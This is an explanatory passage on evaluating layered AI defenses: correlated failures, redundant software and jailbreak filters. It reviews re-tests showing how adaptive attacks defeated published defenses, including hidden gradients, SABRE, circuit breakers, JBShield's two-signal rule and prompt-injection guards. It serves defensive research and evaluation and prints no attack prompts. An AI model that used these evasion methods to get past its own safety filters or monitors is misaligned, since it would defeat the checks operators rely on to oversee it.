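Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. That happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed. Programs from different universities shared faults, so similar teaching doesn't explain the result. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases.

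Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of multi-version programming still criticized the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Why varying difficulty is enough

Programs or filters can fail together without sharing code, training data or designers. All it takes is that some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two versions fail independently on each particular input, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

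E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product from the multiplication argument. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose 80 of 100 attacks are crude and two filters always catch them. The other 20 are disguised, and each filter independently has a 50% chance of missing each one. Each filter then misses 10 attacks on average, and both miss the same 5 on average. If their misses were independent across all 100 attacks, both would miss only 1 on average. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, although neither filter influences the other, because any attack that one filter misses must be disguised, so the other filter is more likely to miss it too.

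*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a later, less pessimistic model by Littlewood and Miller, in which the inputs that are difficult for development method A can differ from those that are difficult for method B. The probability that both versions fail is then E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts. If the second filter in the example had trouble with a different 20 attacks from the first, no attack would get past both.

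This is the theoretical case for combining defenses that work on different principles. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They also pointed out that a pair of very different programs can be worse than a pair of similar ones if one of the different programs is unreliable enough.

Independence is hard to confirm by testing because joint failures are rare. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. Evaluators of AI defenses can accept higher failure rates, but they often have only about a hundred attacks to test with.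 If two defenses each miss 10% of those attacks and their failures are independent, both should miss only about one of the same attacks.

### Seven defenses around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to measure whether AI defenses fail together. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| What the defenses have in common | How to test it | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
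| The same harmful requests | Attack each defense separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether an attacker can get the same requests past both defenses |
| The same prompts | Send identical prompts to every defense | Whether both defenses miss the same input, which is what ρ in the formula measures |
| The same stack | Attack all the defenses together | The risk that an operator faces |

None of the three can be calculated from the others. An attacker might get the same request past each of two defenses with a different prompt, even though each defense would have blocked the prompt that got past the other. A stack also runs its defenses in sequence, so one may change what the next receives.

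The researchers tested seven defenses on Vicuna, the older open model that Luo and Han also used. They ran an automated search for prompts that would get the model to answer 100 harmful requests, adapting the prompts to each defense. They repeated every search three times.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable wording | 72% |
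| Token filter | Blocks text with abnormal surface patterns | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the model's internal activity | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage of processing | 75% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% |
| Perturbation vote | Answers several slightly altered copies and follows the majority | 65% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify prompts and answers | 3% |

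Across the 15 pairs of defenses that don't include the guard model, the correlation between which requests got past the two defenses ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. This looks like strong evidence that the defenses share weaknesses.

But the researchers also compared the three runs against the undefended model with each other. The pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Weaknesses shared by defenses can't explain these correlations, because these runs had no defenses. The runs agreed because some requests are easier to get answered than others, which is the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

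The correlation between two defenses therefore has to exceed 0.620 before it is evidence of anything about the defenses themselves. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded it by at most 0.026, which is far too little to interpret, since the three baseline values differ by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair is 0.34 wide. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

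The defenses did not fail independently, since their failures had a correlation of around 0.6, but the experiment can't attribute that correlation to the defenses. One reason is that five of the six defenses other than the guard model changed attack success by 2 points or less, as the table shows. Attacking a defense that has almost no effect is nearly the same as attacking the bare model again, so these pairs could hardly have differed from the baseline. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether effective defenses fail on the same attacks.

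The guard model's correlations with the other defenses were low, between 0.01 and 0.11, mostly because the guard rarely failed. It missed 3% of attacks and the likelihood filter missed 72%, so their correlation of 0.11 was about as high as it could be.

### How much the grader mattered

An unreliable grader can distort a correlation, so Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their AI grader. In 4.7% of cases, it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded when it judged the same response a second time. A second AI grader agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of responses, depending on the run.

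To test whether grading noise explained the baseline, the researchers had the grader judge the same responses in two separate batches. The two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.926, while the separate attack runs correlated at only 0.620. Most of the disagreement between the runs therefore came from chance in the search, and little came from grading.

The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly where attacks had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for most defenses, so the researchers had the second grader judge those responses instead. One author labeled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and counted more successful attacks than the graders had. Using those labels moved the baseline to 0.594 and left no pair above it. The main finding therefore doesn't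 depend on the grader, but differences of a few points between individual defenses might.

### Identical prompts

The researchers next sent the same 800 adversarial prompts to every defense. The guard model blocked 786 of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so both passed on the undefended model's answers unchanged, and their correlation was 1. A tester who left the undefended model out of the comparison might have reported that the two defenses share every weakness.

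The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an attack that adds unnatural text to requests, but none of the fluent prompts. So its overlap with any other defense depends on which attacks a tester uses.

A defense can also block many prompts and still make little difference. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 2, an old open model from Meta that refuses more readily than Vicuna. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so nearly the same attacks succeeded with and without it (correlation 0.965).

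### The assembled stack

Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack around Vicuna and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone. This difference was too small to interpret, so the researchers removed the guard model and attacked the other six defenses together.

Multiplying the six success rates in the table predicts that 14% of requests will get past the full stack. But each rate is already lowered by the requests that the bare model resists, so the product counts those requests six times. A better prediction is the share of requests that got past all six defenses in the separate tests, which was 47%. The assembled stack let through 57%.

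Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the defenses, but chance in the attack could explain much of it. A request counts toward the 47% only if it succeeded in six separate runs, whereas an attack on the assembled stack has to succeed in only one. By the formula above, two runs against a model with no defenses would both succeed on 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26), 7 points below the single-run rate. The researchers also attacked four pairs of defenses as small stacks and found gaps of 7 to 9 points.

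Predictions from separate tests were too optimistic in all five of these comparisons, whatever the cause. The prediction for the six defenses around Llama 2 was also too optimistic, at 1.3% compared with an actual result of 6.3%.

False refusals give better evidence of interaction, because the researchers used a fixed set of harmless requests and no search. Of the 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven defenses when each was tested separately. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no defense refused alone, and the count was the same in all three repeats. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model produces its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless requests, which came from a collection designed to test for false refusals.

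Overlap is an advantage for false refusals, because two defenses that refuse the same harmless requests inconvenience users less than two that refuse different ones. If the seven defenses had refused independently at their individual rates, together they would have refused 81% of the first set. Overlap seemed to lower that rate by 21 percentage points, but the assembled stack showed none of this reduction.

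### A second attack and a stronger model

The ranking of the defenses changed with the attack. In a second attack, another language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies. It used about a thirtieth as many tries as the first attack and did much worse against six of the defenses, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack. An operator who relied on the first attack would have kept the guard, probably correctly, but would have greatly overestimated its protection. The baseline correlation between runs of the second attack was 0.296, and again no pair of defenses had a correlation clearly above the baseline.

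Measuring whether defenses fail together requires failures, and there were few on Llama 2. Without defenses, attacks succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the correlations between runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which is too unstable a baseline for any comparison. The full stack of defenses let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request, and the bare model had already refused half of the first set of harmless requests. The method therefore works best where its results matter least, on weak defenses and weak models.

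### Model judges and written rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared defenses that work on more clearly different principles. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models that read each proposed action and judged whether to allow it. Yang tested them on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command, 560 of them labeled "block". Every defense received the same actions, and no attacker adapted to the defenses.

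| Pair | Miss rates separately | Prediction if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of 0.43 for the two judges, close to the 0.44 in the example with disguised attacks. It gives a correlation of about zero for the rules and the judge.

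Yang converts such results into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would miss as little as the real stack does. If P is the fraction that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

n = ln P / ln g.

Each judge missed 59 of the 560 actions and both missed 29, so n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) = 1.32. The two judges together were therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to 2.06 independent layers.

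Two layers that miss exactly the same actions get a score of 1. If their miss rates differ, the minimum score is higher, and a score near 2 may be very weak evidence that they miss different actions. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored at least 1.91, but the minimum for such a pair was above 1.8.

Adding judges brought limited gains. If a judge's request for human review counts as a miss, the four judges together amounted to 1.65 layers, and pairs of judges to between 1.22 and 1.44. Pairing the rules with one judge gave 1.86 to 2.09 layers. A fifth judge, from another vendor, overlapped with the others about as much as they overlapped with each other. Using judges from several companies is therefore a weak substitute for using a different kind of defense.

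### Better rules, same stack

Yang also found that improving a defense's own score doesn't always help the stack catch more attacks. Adding a pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, again counting requests for review as misses. Yang then checked what the rule layer added to each of the four possible sets of three judges. Without the pack, the rule layer caught 86 of the actions that the judges had missed, counting an action once for each set that missed it. With the pack, it caught the same 86, because the judges had already caught everything that the new rules did.

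The pack even increased the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, because it removed misses that only the rules had made. By the same count, a fourth judge added 22 catches, far fewer than the rules did. A buyer who compared the miss rates of each defense running alone would not see any of this. The pack may still be useful to an operator who has no judges, or as a backup if the judges fail.

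Such rankings also depend on whether a request for human review counts as a catch. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those actions count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and all five favored the judge when reviews counted as catches. The 9.8% figure is the right one for an operator who has no one to carry out the reviews.

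Defenses whose failures rarely overlap can still miss many attacks. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas its default rules were not written for, such as cloud identity and network traffic. Every defense missed most of the commands collected by another research team, and the failures of pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

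The main result is also less precise than "1.3% against a predicted 1.4%" suggests, because seven joint misses in 560 actions are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang concludes that formal tests did not establish independence. The tests do support the finding that the rules overlapped with the judges much less than the judges did with each other. Yang found the same pattern after collecting the verdicts again with fixed model versions. This check mattered because the vendor had served a different version of one judge in 50 of the original 112 batches.

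### When an overlapping layer is worth adding

A layer can help a great deal even when its failures are correlated with those of other layers. In the opening example, the second filter cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5.5%, and Yang's second judge cut the miss rate by half. Littlewood and colleagues report that, despite the shared failures among the 27 separately written programs, systems in which three of them voted were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of those systems were less reliable than some single programs.

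But a second layer can also add no protection. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as stacks did better than its stronger member alone, so the second defense would have added delay and false refusals without stopping more attacks. All six weaker defenses together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. That stack also refused 82% of the first set of harmless requests, which most businesses would not accept for an 8-point improvement.

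Alotaibi and Ahmed used attackers that adapted to each defense, but tested two old, small models, and most of their defenses hardly worked. Yang tested recent judges that caught most dangerous actions, but no attacker tried to evade the judges. The low overlap between rules and judges is therefore promising for an agent's ordinary mistakes but much less certain for deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only the judge could stop it.

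The older reliability models have the same limitation, because they assume that inputs arrive with fixed probabilities. Attackers choose their inputs and can look for the ones that every layer misses. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that staged attacks could defeat a layered pipeline that had performed well against earlier attacks. Both Alotaibi and Ahmed and Yang therefore recommend measuring the assembled stack. Overlap measurements can help an operator decide which defenses to try together, but they can't replace testing the combination with attacks.

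## What re-examinations of published defenses found

Attacking the assembled stack is informative only if the attack can find the stack's weaknesses. Researchers learned how often attacks fail to do this from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. For years, papers reported strong results for defenses against such inputs, and other researchers then repeated the tests and found that most of the reported protection did not exist.

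Most of these studies report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attackers usually know the model and the defense in full but may alter each image only up to a fixed limit. The test images often come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photos.

### Weak defenses in combination

Feature squeezing is a defense that simplifies an image by reducing the number of colors and by smoothing, and flags the image if the classifier's output changes too much. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi tested the two methods separately and together on MNIST. Color reduction alone detected 90.3% of successful adversarial examples, smoothing alone 86.8%, and the two together 98.2%. Combining them made sense because color reduction removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large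 changes to a few. But the attacks in this comparison were not adapted to the defense.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of how it worked and fooled it on every image they tried. They compared defenses by how much an attack had to alter an image, called distortion. On MNIST the average distortion was 1.38 with no defense, 3.86 with color reduction alone and 4.76 with the combined detector. On CIFAR-10 the combined detector was easier to fool (0.60) than color reduction alone (0.95). The detector tolerated some disagreement between the simplified versions, which may be why adding a method didn't help there.

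He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different teams had designed separately. The distortion needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Adversarial examples made to fool either of two detectors also fooled the third 92% to 96% of the time, so the third added little.

Xu, Evans and Qi responded in the final version of *Feature Squeezing*, which lowers the MNIST detection threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The adversarial examples that He and colleagues made scored 0.209 on average, so the new threshold would catch a typical one. According to the paper, the attack then succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. Xu, Evans and Qi also object that He and colleagues set no limit on how far a pixel could change. The objection is fair, but a detector that fails on 68% of images is still far from the 98.2% detection rate in the original comparison.

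### Defenses that hid the gradient

Attackers usually search for a successful alteration by following the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. A defense can make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, without making the classifier any harder to fool. The attack then fails because it searches in the wrong direction and misses alterations that would still work.

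*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defenses withstood attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven defenses relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set. They could not weaken the claims made for the other two, which used forms of adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples).

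One of the defeated defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers had tested it on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, so the re-test overturned that comparison as well as the main reported figure.

| Configuration | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
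| Adversarial training alone | | 47% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, the encoding appears to raise accuracy by 33 points under the original attack but lowers it by 17 under the stronger one. Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to training against the original, weak attack, which did not prepare the model for a better one. The original paper contained a warning sign. An attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well as one without it, but the full-access attack cut accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%.

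PixelDefend, which tries to clean an image before the model classifies it, had a claimed accuracy of 46%. The re-test found 9%, and adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no benefit.

The re-examiners also made a mistake, in their test of Stochastic Activation Pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. They had reported 0% accuracy for it, but Carlini's code left out a step that averages many runs of the network, so they had tested a weakened copy of the defense. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), by Carlini and Dhillon, one of the defense's designers, corrected the error. Against the correct version, the published attack no longer worked, and accuracy returned to the level in the original paper. A different attack then cut it to 0.1%. The conclusion that the defense fails was still right, but the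 evidence for it was wrong for two years, and the error was found only because both teams had released their code.

### A component that stops only the test

Hidden gradients are a particular problem for ablation. Let *v* be the share of inputs for which some successful attack exists within the limits, and let *d* be the share of those for which the test's attack finds one. The measured attack success rate is then *v* × *d*. An ablation is meant to measure how much a component lowers *v*, but a component that hides gradients can reduce the measured rate by lowering *d* instead.

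Suppose that *v* and *d* are both 100% without a component, and that adding it leaves *v* at 100% but lowers *d* to 20%. Measured attack success falls from 100% to 20%, so the ablation shows an 80-point reduction from the component. An attacker who searches differently would still succeed 100% of the time. Testing more images would make the 80-point estimate more precise but would not reveal that it depends on the search method.

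Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a component whose only effect was to lower *d*. One defense combined several classifiers and passed their outputs through an exponential and then a logarithm. These two operations cancel out in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they made the gradient numerically unstable, so the attack failed. The defense's paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the two operations, corrected the attack's objective and ran the attack from several starting points, accuracy fell below 5%.

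### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of developers who tested their new defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences and weakened every one, which suggests that attempting an adaptive attack is much easier than carrying out a good one.

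Three of the re-tests show how a component's measured benefit on CIFAR-10 changed.

| Component | Accuracy without it | With it, original test | With it, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference: blends the image with others and averages the answers | 42.5% | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net: deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | over 40% | about 50% | 32% |
| k-Winners-Take-All: keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | over 40% | 50.0% | 0.16% |

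(All three rows use models with some form of adversarial training. The figure of "over 40%" is for adversarial training alone on the same type of network.)

The benefit of Mixup Inference fell from about 14.5 points to 1.4, and the other two components, ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All, turned out to be harmful. Each original test had a different flaw. The test of Mixup Inference averaged the results of several attacks that had each failed, and the test of ME-Net did not properly account for its randomness. The developers of k-Winners-Take-All deliberately designed it to destroy the gradient, then tested it mainly with attacks that need a gradient.

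Tramèr and colleagues also used ablation. Their attack on a version of ME-Net without adversarial training reduced accuracy to 15% but no further. To find out why, they removed the reconstruction step and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining protection therefore seemed to come from training on damaged images, and little from reconstructing images during use. This ablation was informative because the researchers already had an attack that worked on the whole defense.

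Some defenses kept part of their claimed protection. One trained a separate detector for each class of image, and Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to withstand their attacks because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The protection its two versions provided fell from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. The researchers contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses. One team did not respond to the first message, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

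### SABRE and its four versions

SABRE filters noise from an input before a classifier processes it. Diallo and Patras presented it at a leading security conference in 2024 and reported that it cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 11%, versus 29% with the best earlier defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed results that no correct evaluation could produce. Accuracy on speech recordings rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under attack. SABRE also classified 93% of images correctly when attackers could change pixels enough to turn any image plain gray.

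The cause was one line of the evaluation code, which replaced the filter's gradient with a crude estimate although the real gradient was available. Diallo and Patras agreed that correcting the line reduced accuracy to 0%. They then released three revisions, and Carlini defeated each.

| Version | Why the supplied attack failed | Attack success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | An estimate replaced the gradient | 100% |
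| First revision, with rounding of pixel values | The gradient pointed away from successful attacks | 21% on MNIST, 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Second revision, with different rounding | The gradient was zero | 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| Third revision, without rounding | The attack made the model more accurate | 96% on CIFAR-10 |

(For the first revision, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model himself, because the developers had not yet released theirs.)

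Carlini traced SABRE's apparent partial success on MNIST, the 21%, to the rounding, which turned every pixel black or white. *Feature Squeezing* had already reported 13% attack success for that step alone, so rounding did better by itself than with SABRE. When Carlini switched to finer rounding, attack success returned to 100%. Diallo and Patras had told Carlini that they left rounding out of their paper because it was not an important detail. An ablation limited to the parts they considered important would therefore not have tested rounding, the only part that worked.

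The SABRE team replied to an early draft of the critique, saying they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks, and considered attacks designed specifically for SABRE to be outside the paper's scope. They explained the higher accuracy under attack by saying that the filter also removes noise from unaltered recordings. A 2019 checklist for such evaluations recommends testing a defense with combinations of its components removed, and Carlini had complained that the paper contained no such tests. The team pointed to an appendix that tests SABRE with and without its "non-core" components, which answers the complaint only in part. Even a complete set of ablations would have been worthless, because the evaluation code had disabled the attack.

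Part of the dispute remained unresolved. The developers told Carlini at different times that rounding was a necessary part of SABRE and that the original experiments had not used it. They also did not check the adversarial examples he sent them for the last version.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to check an attack before trusting its failure. The defended model is modified so that every tested image is guaranteed to have a successful alteration, and the attack is then run to see whether it finds one. This sets *v* to 100% in the notation above, so the attack's success rate estimates *d*.

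The test has four steps for each image.

1. Make many altered copies, some well within the permitted limit and some exactly at it.
2. Keep the defended model's inner layers, but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the two groups of copies perfectly. Every copy at the limit now counts as a successful attack on the original image. If no such layer exists, skip the image.
3. Run the original evaluation's attack on the modified model and record whether it succeeds.
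4. Try about as many random alterations as the attack used, to make sure that the planted weakness isn't too easy to find.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. For defenses that include a detector, the researchers add a reversed version of the test, in which the attack has to find an altered image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of the two versions.

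Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already defeated most of these defenses, but two of the failures led to new discoveries. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because the code let parts of the model keep changing during the attack. Correcting this and running the attack for longer raised that rate to 100% and cut the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. In the other, the attack had not taken the detector into account, and a better attack cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

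The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack itself was sound but was set to move the model away from its current answer rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not expose this fault. For the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time.

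Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had defeated defenses. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim that no attack succeeds, but not a reason to doubt an attack that did succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues take the four failures to mean that even better attacks exist, which is plausible. Because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed, the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

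In an ablation, it is useful to compare how well the attack finds planted weaknesses with the component on and off. If the attack finds them only when the component is off, the component is interfering with the attack, so the difference in attack success can't be credited to protection.

### Circuit breakers

The same pattern has appeared in defenses for language models. The next section covers twelve of them, which a 2025 study re-tested. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou and colleagues trained two open models to disrupt their own internal processing when it starts to lead to harmful output. One of their tests used an attack on the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model converts words into. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on the other.

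Schwinn and Geisler repeated that test in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and reached 100% on both. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to one of its settings, and that letting the model generate several answers per attack instead of one helped.

In the re-test of circuit breakers, the improved attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary open models, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. The attack requires direct access to the embeddings, which users of a commercial service don't have. The re-test therefore removes the evidence that circuit breakers protect a model that anyone can download and modify, but it does not overturn the original paper's results for other attacks, such as those using altered images or requests in other languages.

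### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that an adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, succeeded 0% of the time. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat this test, because the original paper did not describe the attack in detail and its code was not public.

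A re-examination of JBShield tested several new attacks. One designed without regard to the defense's detector succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, which alone would have suggested that the defense worked. The final attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the part of JBShield that steers the model's answers. These percentages exclude requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Across all 100 requests, the rates were 47% and 27%.

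In the strongest setting, the jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold for every prompt, but the harmful-content signal always fell below its own. JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals are above their thresholds, so suppressing one was enough to evade it. A rule that flagged either signal would have caught all of these prompts, but it would probably also have blocked more harmless ones, and the attackers would have responded to it.

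Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which measures 15 values across three layers of the model and flags unusual combinations. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attempt succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps.

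That is a large improvement against this kind of attack, but the 7% is not an upper limit. RTV's own designers measured it, just as JBShield's designers measured its 0%. The average attempt used 515 of the 600 steps allowed, so an attacker allowed more steps might do better. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that making an attack slower does not make a model more robust. An attacker could also use a different method. RTV detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes natural-sounding prompts, while JBShield detected 77%. RTV also did worse than JBShield on two of the other eight standard attacks, although it matched or beat JBShield on the remaining six without needing examples of jailbreaks for calibration. All the tests used one model.

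### Whether re-examiners choose weak targets

Re-examining only defenses that already look weak would exaggerate the failure rate. Carlini chose SABRE because its published figures were impossible, and most of the defenses that Zimmermann and colleagues used were already known to fail, so neither study can be used to estimate how many defenses fail.

The objection has less force against Athalye and colleagues, who took one conference and tried to cover every defense there that was said to withstand fully informed attackers. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one with a weaker claim, and two of the nine they tested held up. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses before testing and reported all of them. All thirteen failed, but that isn't a failure rate for the field either, because they selected for variety and took only one defense where several shared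 an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. Still, all thirteen had passed peer review at leading conferences, and at least one looked strong to Tramèr and colleagues before they weakened it.

The re-examiners are also a small group who could share a blind spot, as the pruning error showed. Carlini is an author of all five studies of image defenses described here, and of the erratum. But a successful attack is much easier to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone with the model can run the altered inputs through it.

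How defenses were chosen for re-examination matters less for ablation than it first appears. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both had credible evidence of a benefit under the attacks their developers used, but each made adversarial training worse under better attacks. Even if such reversals are uncommon, an evaluator can't rule one out from the size of the on/off difference.

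## Repeating the attack for each configuration

Switching a defense off can change which attack works best. An ablation can replay the same attacks in both configurations, which ignores this change, or let the attacker search again in each, which accounts for it. The two procedures measure different effects and can lead to different conclusions about which defenses are worth keeping.

### Two effects of one defense

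Let S be the full stack, S∖d the same stack without defense d, and R(S, a) the success rate of attack a against S. With a fixed attack, the effect of d is

R(S∖d, a) − R(S, a).

An adaptive attacker uses the best attack available against each configuration, so the effect becomes

maxₐ R(S∖d, a) − maxₐ R(S, a).

Suppose attackers have two routes. Route A succeeds 60% of the time without d, and d blocks it completely. Route B succeeds 50% of the time whether d is on or off. A tester who replays route A measures a 60-point effect. But an adaptive attacker switches to route B when d is on, so d's effect is only 10 points, a drop in attack success from 60% to 50%. The same calculation produced the 1-point effect described earlier for WildGuard against attackers who can send pictures instead of text.

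A fixed test can also understate what d contributes. A tester who replays route B will conclude that d does nothing. A company could easily make this mistake by collecting the attacks that got past its full stack and reusing them as a test set, because d doesn't stop those attacks. If the company then dropped d, it would reopen route A and raise attack success from 50% to 60%.

Let a₀ be the best attack against S∖d and a₁ the best against S. Then

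R(S∖d, a₁) − R(S, a₁) ≤ adaptive effect ≤ R(S∖d, a₀) − R(S, a₀).

The left side holds because a₁ can't beat a₀ when d is off, and the right side holds because a₀ can't beat a₁ when d is on. In the example, this gives 0 ≤ 10 ≤ 60. Attacks tuned to the system without d therefore tend to overstate d's value, and attacks tuned to the full stack tend to understate it. Weak attacks can also understate it, because they rarely succeed even when d is off.

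### Twelve published defenses

The image-classifier re-tests had already shown how far fixed and adaptive results can differ, but many developers of defenses for language models still tested them on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve such defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the kind of attack they thought most promising, from options that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

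Two of the defenses reword the prompt to help the model distinguish the user's request from untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved data, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Attacks written as ordinary text succeeded every time against circuit breakers, so even attackers who can't manipulate embeddings can defeat that defense.

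These figures mostly describe systems with the defense on, but an ablation also needs results with it off. They still set an upper limit on the adaptive effect, because no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time. If attackers succeed 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, it can't lower their success rate by more than 4 points in that test. Attackers succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a small classifier that looks for injected instructions, so it could lower their success rate by up to 29 points.

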